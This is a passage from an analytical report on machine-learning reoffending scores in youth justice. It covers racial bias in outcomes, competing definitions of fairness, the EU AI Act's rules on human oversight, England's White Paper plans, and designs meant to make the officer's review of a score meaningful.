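Expert opinion from the United States makes the concern plausible, although it is not a measurement for Catalonia. The radio station WBJB (2025) quotes Josh Rovner of the Sentencing Project, a group that campaigns against incarceration. He and other experts say that offending differs little by race among children, but policing differs a great deal between neighbourhoods.

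*Racial Differences in Juvenile Recidivism Rates for Youth with Low Dynamic Risk*, a master's thesis by Williams (2026), compared Black and White youths in Florida whose scores on an assessment tool were in the lowest third for changeable risk factors. After Williams balanced the two groups on their records, families and neighbourhoods, the Black youths were still substantially more likely to have a new arrest, court finding or placement within a year. Williams suggests that closer surveillance, harsher responses during supervision and less access to support may explain the gap, though unrecorded differences could also contribute. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), which is not specific to young people, similarly suggests that housing, employment and social support affect reoffending in ways that risk scores miss.

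Williams found that the tool underestimated the recorded outcomes of Black youths. A developer must either accept this error or recalibrate the tool, which would raise Black youths' scores. If the outcomes differ because police watch Black youths more closely, higher scores would lead the agency to supervise them more closely as well and find more breaches, which would appear to confirm the scores.

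Neighbourhoods raise a similar problem. *Community Context and Risk Assessment* (2025) followed 2,877 young people in Florida and found that past detention predicted rearrest within a year. Living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood did not directly predict rearrest, but it strengthened the link between past detention and rearrest. A random forest can learn this pattern and give a boy from a poor district a higher score than a boy with the same record from a richer one. The higher score might be accurate, but it would also penalise the boy for where he lives, which is the objection Case and Haines raised to England's scores.

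If the outcome is biased, it is also unclear what society would lose by using a fairer model. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) examined data on adults from the COMPAS tool and found that common models increased the racial bias already in the data. They argue that when a fairness constraint makes a model worse at predicting rearrest, society has not necessarily lost anything, since rearrest was never a neutral measure of crime. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a lower AUC as proof of danger to the public. But as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes, so it is hard to show that a constrained model predicts actual offending better.

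Reconvictions would be a somewhat better outcome measure than arrests because, as *Rethinking Juvenile Recidivism* points out, an arrest does not show that the young person committed the offence. But reconvictions would still miss offences that police never discovered.

### Whether practitioners correct the disparity or add to it

A practitioner who knows that a boy's arrests reflect heavy policing could discount them, but she could also bring her own prejudices. In *Probation Officer Assessments of Risk when the Youth Look Different*, Munoz, Perrault and Vincent (2021) looked for signs of bias in the SAVRY ratings that 137 juvenile probation officers in five American states gave to 1,308 young people. About half of the young people had an officer of their own race or ethnicity.

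Officers gave similar overall ratings to youths of their own race, 13% of whom they rated High, and to other youths, 11% of whom they rated High. But they weighed five of the 24 risk factors differently, including poor school achievement, rejection by peers and low empathy. When one of these factors was high, officers gave higher overall ratings to youths of their own race. The effects were small, but they were the opposite of the leniency the researchers had expected.

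Vincent, Munoz and Perrault (2021) also followed about 1,200 of the young people for an average of just over a year. The officers' ratings predicted reoffending about equally well whether or not the officer and the young person were the same race.

These findings are reassuring only about bias that depends on whether the officer and the youth are of the same race. If Black and White officers both overestimated the risk of Black youths, comparing same-race with different-race pairs would not reveal it. The officers also had no machine-learning score to react to.

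The experiment by McPhee and colleagues tested for a bias that officers might share by varying Michael's race as well as his risk label. Judges and probation staff put his chance of reoffending at 41% when he was White and 36% when he was Black. The label affected their estimates similarly for both, and their recommended sanctions did not differ by race. Participants may have guessed that the experiment was about race and answered carefully. The researchers also excluded participants who failed a question about Michael's race, and more of those who read about a Black Michael failed it.

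People may respond to a score differently depending on whom it describes. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this with 554 lay people and real cases of adult defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested or miss a court date. Some also saw a machine-learning score. Participants could see each defendant's race, which the model did not use. For each defendant, Green and Chen measured the score's influence with a version of the weight of advice, comparing the average estimates of participants who did and did not see the score.

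When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for defendants of both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones, so a higher score moved people's estimates more when the defendant was Black. People also set their estimates above the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about White defendants. Much of this gap came from people double-counting earlier arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants.

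The first difference would have little practical effect. A score would have to be at least about 41% to move Ryan's officer from 30% to her agency's threshold of 36% if its influence were 0.54, or at least about 39% if its influence were 0.68. Two boys whom she judged alike would therefore receive different recommendations only if their scores fell in the narrow range between about 39% and 41%.

Seeing the score also reduced false alarms for both races, by a similar proportion of the improvement possible for each. Participants who saw it still wrongly flagged 18% of Black defendants and 9% of White ones. The model alone wrongly flagged fewer people of each race than they did, although its errors also fell more often on Black defendants. The participants were lay people, and trained officers might do better.

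Professionals' judgements may also be racially biased. In *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, Foltz, Badolato and colleagues (2025) studied 5,121 emergency visits for mental health problems at a children's hospital. Black youths had four times the odds of being flagged as a high aggression risk compared with White youths, despite similar answers on the assessment tool. The study does not establish why. A youth justice agency could run the same check by comparing, by race, the orders that officers recommend for young people with the same score.

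### Which kind of equality should count for a child

People who want equal false positive rates argue that a child who would have stayed out of trouble gains nothing from intensive supervision and may be harmed by it, and that his chance of receiving it should not depend on his nationality. The news organisation ProPublica made a similar argument about adult defendants assessed with COMPAS. Critics, including the statistician Sam Corbett-Davies, replied that differences in false positive rates between groups can arise from real differences in risk.

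Comparing boys and girls gives the critics some support. In Catalonia, 40% of boys and 20% of girls reoffended, and logistic regressions that used background facts wrongly flagged boys three or four times as often as girls. Few people see this as discrimination against boys. Those who object to the gap for foreign youths therefore need a further reason, such as a history of discrimination or heavier policing. Such reasons are often strong for foreign and Black youths.

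Equalising the rates would usually require a separate cut-off for each group. Two boys with the same 45% predicted risk could then receive different orders because only one is a Spanish national, and Miron and colleagues doubt that a court could easily justify this. Tolan and colleagues add that a higher cut-off for a minority could leave more of its high-risk youths without any intervention. If those youths reoffended, the group's record would get worse.

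The main alternative is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that people with equal risk should receive equal decisions. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test of both human and algorithmic decisions. The test estimates each person's risk from all the available facts, then checks whether people with the same risk receive the same decision, whatever their group. Applied to police stops in New York, it showed that officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15 percentage points more often than White pedestrians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon.

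An agency could use this test to compare the orders that officers recommend with and without a score. The test works well for weapons because a search shows whether someone has one, but estimates of a young person's risk usually come from arrests. If police arrest foreign youths more readily than others, the estimates of those youths' risk will be too high, and an agency could pass the test while supervising them too closely.

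Whether a model counts as biased can depend on the definition of fairness used. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) found that such models were biased against Black people under several definitions, but under others they were either unbiased or biased against White people. An agency should choose its definition before seeing the results, because afterwards it could probably find one that its model satisfies.

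The best guide to that choice is probably what a flag leads to. Miron and colleagues note that a false positive directly harms the defendant, while a false negative mainly endangers the public. A false negative can also deprive a child of help. If a flag sends a boy to a closed home or intensive probation, an unequal false positive rate is a serious injustice, and the Catalan models would do most harm to foreign youths. If a flag only brings the offer of a tutor or a place at a youth club, the children who lose most are those the model fails to flag. The Catalan models failed to flag Spanish reoffenders more often than foreign ones.

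## What the law asks of the human role, and designs meant to make it real

Agencies that use risk scores usually rely on the officer to catch wrong flags. She can do that only if she knows what the score leaves out, has time to think about it and has the authority to depart from it. If she approves forty scores in an afternoon, her role is a formality. EU law will soon require human oversight of scores like Ryan's, and ministers in England and Wales have promised it, but how to check that the oversight works remains unsettled in both places.

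### The EU ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their behaviour or economic situation. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

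Ryan's score looks like profiling, because a computer processes data about him to predict his behaviour. The exception doesn't obviously cover the score, because "involvement in a criminal activity" most naturally means a crime that has already happened. Ryan has admitted his crime, and his officer wants to know whether he will commit another.

The European Commission nevertheless treats reoffending scores as legal. One example in its *Law Enforcement* is a tool that helps probation officers advise on parole. The Commission reasons that a conviction is a verifiable fact linking the person to crime, so the score does not rest solely on profiling. It applies the same reasoning to a police tool that scores detained youth suspects. This is harder to accept, because a suspect may be innocent and an arrest partly reflects where the police patrol. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and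 a court could disagree with them. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A score for a child who has never offended, built from school absences and family circumstances, is not based on any such fact and would probably be illegal. The ban applies to any user, so a school or social services department could not avoid it by leaving the police uninvolved. The school or department might instead try to avoid the ban by predicting a need for family support rather than crime.

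### Whether a youth probation service is "high-risk"

Reoffending scores not covered by the ban are generally on the Act's high-risk list. Point 6(d) of that list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI systems that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess the risk of a person offending or reoffending.

The term includes more than the police. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give probation and parole services as examples, because they carry out criminal penalties. The test is the task an organisation performs, so a youth probation service that supervises court orders would count even if it belonged to a welfare ministry. If it also ran voluntary parenting courses, an AI system used only for those would fall outside point 6. The Act therefore applies to Catalonia's youth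 justice service, but not to those of Singapore or England.

All five hybrid designs would be high-risk, because the Commission says that human involvement does not change the classification. Developers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles people. The exemption covers a tool that checks whether an officer has filled in every field of a risk form. It does not cover a language model that rates Ryan's friendships from interview notes and passes the rating to a random forest, because the Commission assesses linked components as one system. High-risk status doesn't make a score lawful if another law forbids it.

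### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Under the current text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
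- interrupt it or stop it

The fourth item could affect the choice of hybrid design, because an agency in the EU would probably have to let an officer depart from a statistical average or a score computed from her ratings. A strict cap on overrides, which some tool developers favour, could also conflict with a right to disregard the output "in any particular situation".

All five items concern what an officer is able to do, and she could have all these abilities and still approve every score. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on developers and so neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. A developer can put a warning on the screen, for example, but can't reduce a caseload. The paper also argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. Awareness may not change behaviour much either, since the justice experts studied by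 Portela and colleagues wanted to keep control but often revised their predictions after seeing the model's.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, also weakened a related duty on training. Agencies originally had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. An agency might argue that handing out a manual meets the new duty, although some child-protection workers in Douglas County admitted they had not read theirs.

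The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed the high-risk rules. These dates now stand:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predictions based solely on profiling | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for reoffending scores, including Article 14 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Same duties for public authorities' systems already in use by then | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

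A youth probation service that starts using a model before December 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, unless the model's design changes significantly. The ban has no such grace period. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement a year after the ban took effect.

### Plans in England and Wales

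The Ministry of Justice's youth justice White Paper, *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (May 2026), commits ministers to explore how machine learning could support early intervention. The ministry says it does not aim to automate decisions and that tools should "inform, not replace, professional judgement". It names stigma, unnecessary criminalisation and bias as risks. It may test such tools through an innovation fund of at least £1.5 million over two years from 2027/28, although other projects are competing for the money.

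The phrase "inform, not replace" best fits the design in which the officer sees the score as advice. The White Paper does not explain what should happen when she disagrees with the score, or how anyone would know whether she had considered it.

In February the justice minister Jake Richards (2026) announced an expert body to advise on these questions. The Ministry of Justice published its terms of reference, *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026), in March. The panel gives advice but makes no decisions, and is due to meet every quarter. The ministry's *Members appointed to the Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026), published in June, lists members including professors of law and criminology, youth justice managers and a security engineer from a bank. The ministry calls the panel independent, although Richards chairs it.

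The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) summarises the panel's first meeting, in late June. Members worried that describing children in terms of risk could itself contribute to criminalising them, and wanted the ministry to speak of needs and strengths, in line with Child First. One pointed out that children change quickly between 11 and 15, so earlier trends may not continue. Others asked for scrutiny of the data, a simple method before a complex one, and results that children and families can understand. Some doubted that services would have the capacity to act on a model's results. The ministry promised to report back at a second meeting in autumn 2026.

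A model trained on rearrests predicts rearrests, even if its output is labelled a "need score". To measure need, a developer would have to train the model on a different outcome, such as whether a child later needed mental health care, or on evidence of which children benefited from help.

The Howard League, a prison reform charity, is wary of the whole approach. In its *The youth justice White Paper* (2026), campaigns director Andrew Neilson warns of a return to "a hyperactive State meddling in young people's lives". Around 3,000 children were in custody in 2007, compared with 345 in March 2026. Neilson blames the earlier figure on policies that rewarded police for arresting children and criminalised those who breached civil orders. He supports early help in proportion to the problem, but finds it hard to know what the promises about machine learning would mean in practice. He argues from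 the history of youth justice and doesn't test any model, but his warning is relevant to what agencies might do when a model flags a child.

### A first offence is harder to predict than reoffending

The panel's terms cover both children who might enter the justice system and those who might become more deeply involved in it. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from children already involved, and it doesn't apply to those who might enter.

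Suppose that 200 of 10,000 children with no record will commit an offence in the next two years. A model has an AUC of 0.70, as in the earlier worked example, and the agency sets a strict cut-off that flags 5% of the children who won't offend. The model correctly flags about 37 of the 200 and wrongly flags 490 others. About 93% of the flags are wrong, and the model misses four-fifths of the children who will offend.

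Human judgement is also a weaker safeguard here. Ryan's officer has an admitted offence and an interview to work from, and a court will question her recommendation. A teacher or social worker who learns that a child has a high score may have none of these. The EU's ban would probably rule out such a score, but it doesn't apply in England and Wales.

### Recording a judgement before showing the score

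For reoffending, where a score is easier to defend, agencies can build the human role into the procedure. In the simplest design, the officer interviews Ryan, rates the items and enters a rating of Moderate with a sentence explaining why. The software locks that entry before showing her the 45% score. She may then change her rating, but the software keeps both versions.

How much this reduces over-reliance is uncertain, because the evidence from Douglas County and Catalonia conflicts. The more certain benefit is that the agency can measure the score's influence. With both ratings on file, it can calculate the weight of advice and later check whether officers' changes made the ratings more accurate. If it keeps only the final rating, it can't tell whether an officer reached the same rating independently or copied the score.

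*Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) describes how adult probation staff in England and Wales use structured professional judgement to set a level for the risk of serious harm. Staff already take an actuarial score into account when they set the level, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that either is right.

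This measure takes some time, and officers may put less effort into a first answer if they expect help, as the lay participants in Catalonia perhaps did. It could also remove a benefit that Grimon and Mills attribute to the score, which is that it summarises a family's history early on. An agency could keep most of that benefit by showing the officer a factual summary of the file first and the score afterwards.

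### Showing uncertainty and the main factors

Setchi and colleagues also built a new model for the Ministry of Justice to predict serious violence by adults, which the ministry has used only for research. They compared three types of model, using records with more than 1,500 variables on 274,811 people in prison or on probation. They recommended explainable boosting machines because these are accurate and people can see how they reach a result.

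An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where p is the predicted probability, b is a starting value and each f gives one input's contribution. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. Suppose that a model of this kind had produced Ryan's score, with a starting value of −0.575, which corresponds to 36%. Truancy adds 0.40, offending with friends adds 0.25, and having no earlier offences subtracts 0.27. The total is −0.195, or 45%. The officer can see that the model has already counted the truancy, so she has no reason to count it again.

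The contributions describe patterns in past cases, not causes. A large figure for truancy doesn't mean better attendance would lower Ryan's risk by that amount.

Uncertainty is harder to present. If 90 of 200 past youths with scores near 45% reoffended, the margin of error around that rate is about 7 percentage points either way, so the whole range is above the agency's threshold of 36%. With the same rate among only 50 youths, the margin would be about 14 points, and the range would include the threshold. An officer who sees the wider range should be much less willing to let the score decide. Both ranges describe the reoffending rate among similar youths, so even a very narrow range would leave it uncertain whether Ryan himself will reoffend.

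There is little evidence that such displays help. Percentages and lists of factors made little difference in the Catalan experiment, and a short note on what the model leaves out might help more.

An agency can find out whether its officers will misread a screen only by testing it on them. Twelve probation officers took part in user research for the serious-violence project. A group that small can reveal a confusing label, but it can't show that a display is safe. Even if none of 12 officers misread it, the true share who would could still be as high as 22%.

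### Asking for written reasons

When an officer overrides the score, the form can have her state which fact justifies the change and whether the model already uses it. The options might be an error in the record, a new fact, or a reason for closer supervision unrelated to the likelihood of reoffending.

Written reasons are more reliable for detecting bad overrides than for preventing them. Overrides were not rare in Québec even though the YLS/CMI requests reasons for them. In the US federal system, the recorded reasons revealed double-counting.

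A tired officer has a reason to agree with the score if disagreeing means writing a paragraph and agreeing takes only a click. Requiring a supervisor's approval seems to have had a similar, slight effect in Allegheny County. Requiring one sentence for every decision, whether or not the officer follows the score, would remove most of the difference in effort. Officers might fall back on stock phrases, so someone has to read what they write.

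### Reviewing agreements as well as overrides

An agency that reviews only overrides will never find over-reliance.

Suppose officers follow the score in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a careful reviewer would find a serious error, such as another boy's record in the file, in 5% of those 900, affecting 45 young people. If a supervisor reviews a random 60 of the 900 cases, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The supervisor should assess each file before seeing the score or the officer's rating, because otherwise the supervisor could defer to them too.

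Reviews prompted by serious charges can't replace a random sample of cases. When someone on probation in England and Wales is charged with an offence such as murder or rape, the Probation Service examines whether its supervision was reasonable. Setchi and colleagues report 579 notifications of such cases for 2022/23. These reviews can expose a risk that officers underestimated, but they will rarely identify anyone whom officers supervised too closely. Officers who know which mistakes lead to a review may also become more cautious.

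At two hours a file, 60 reviews would take 120 hours. Reviewers will disagree among themselves, as the Singapore raters did when they scored the same files. A different rating is therefore a reason to look at the file again and doesn't prove the officer wrong.

### Local validation and re-testing

Before officers see any scores, the agency should run the finished model on its own past cases and compare the predictions with what happened. It should check calibration near the threshold where decisions change, separately for groups such as girls and ethnic minorities. It should repeat the test every year and decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model.

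The case for this measure is the strongest, because few models have been tested on outside data and accuracy can drop sharply from one year's cases to another's, as it did in New South Wales.

A local service may have too few cases to test a model reliably. If it has 150 cases a year and 38% of them reoffend, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.09, too wide to distinguish a useful model from a poor one. Pooling cases from ten such services would reduce the margin to about ±0.03, but the pooled result could hide a failure in one of them. Testing a model on small minorities requires even more data. In the EU, the Omnibus removes one legal obstacle by allowing agencies that use high-risk systems, as well as developers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias.

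Testing can also keep an agency from collecting data it doesn't need. Setchi and colleagues obtained records from two police forces for about 24,000 people, 8.7% of their sample. They found no evidence that these records significantly improved the ministry's predictions, although they had too little police data to test many of their ideas. In the White Paper, the government hopes to combine more information about children, and that idea deserves the same kind of test before services start sharing the information.

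Some critics would put the institution's duty before the officer's. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal by Green that would require an agency to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it for democratic approval. For a youth probation service, this could mean showing that officers who see the score make better recommendations than officers who don't. This would be slow and expensive, but the service would no longer rely on one officer with forty files to make up for a bad model.

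### Letting the young person contest the score

Article 14 gives powers to the people who oversee a system, but not to the person it scores. Other parts of the Act provide a right to an explanation of individual decisions and a right to complain to a regulator, but neither helps much when a sixteen-year-old is due to be sentenced the following week.

In a workable procedure, the officer would tell Ryan and his mother before the report goes to court that she has used a score, and show them the main facts behind it in plain language. They would have a few days to dispute any of those facts. Someone other than the officer would check the disputed facts, and the agency would run the model again. If his mother proved that the school had recorded hospital appointments as truancy, removing the 0.40 for truancy would lower Ryan's score from 45% to about 35.5%, just under the threshold for intensive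 probation.

This depends on a model whose inputs people can read, which favours a simple count or an explainable boosting machine over a random forest. The agency must also be open about using a score. The criminologist Pamela Ugwudike recommends that probation services make their processes transparent, provide regular training and use tools only as guides, and she expects openness to increase trust in their decisions.

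The procedure would delay some reports, and confident families would probably use it more than frightened ones, so children would need an advocate. It also works only for errors in a child's own record. Ryan could show that he was in hospital on a given day, but not that the police had made more arrests in his neighbourhood than in others and that the model was trained on those arrests.
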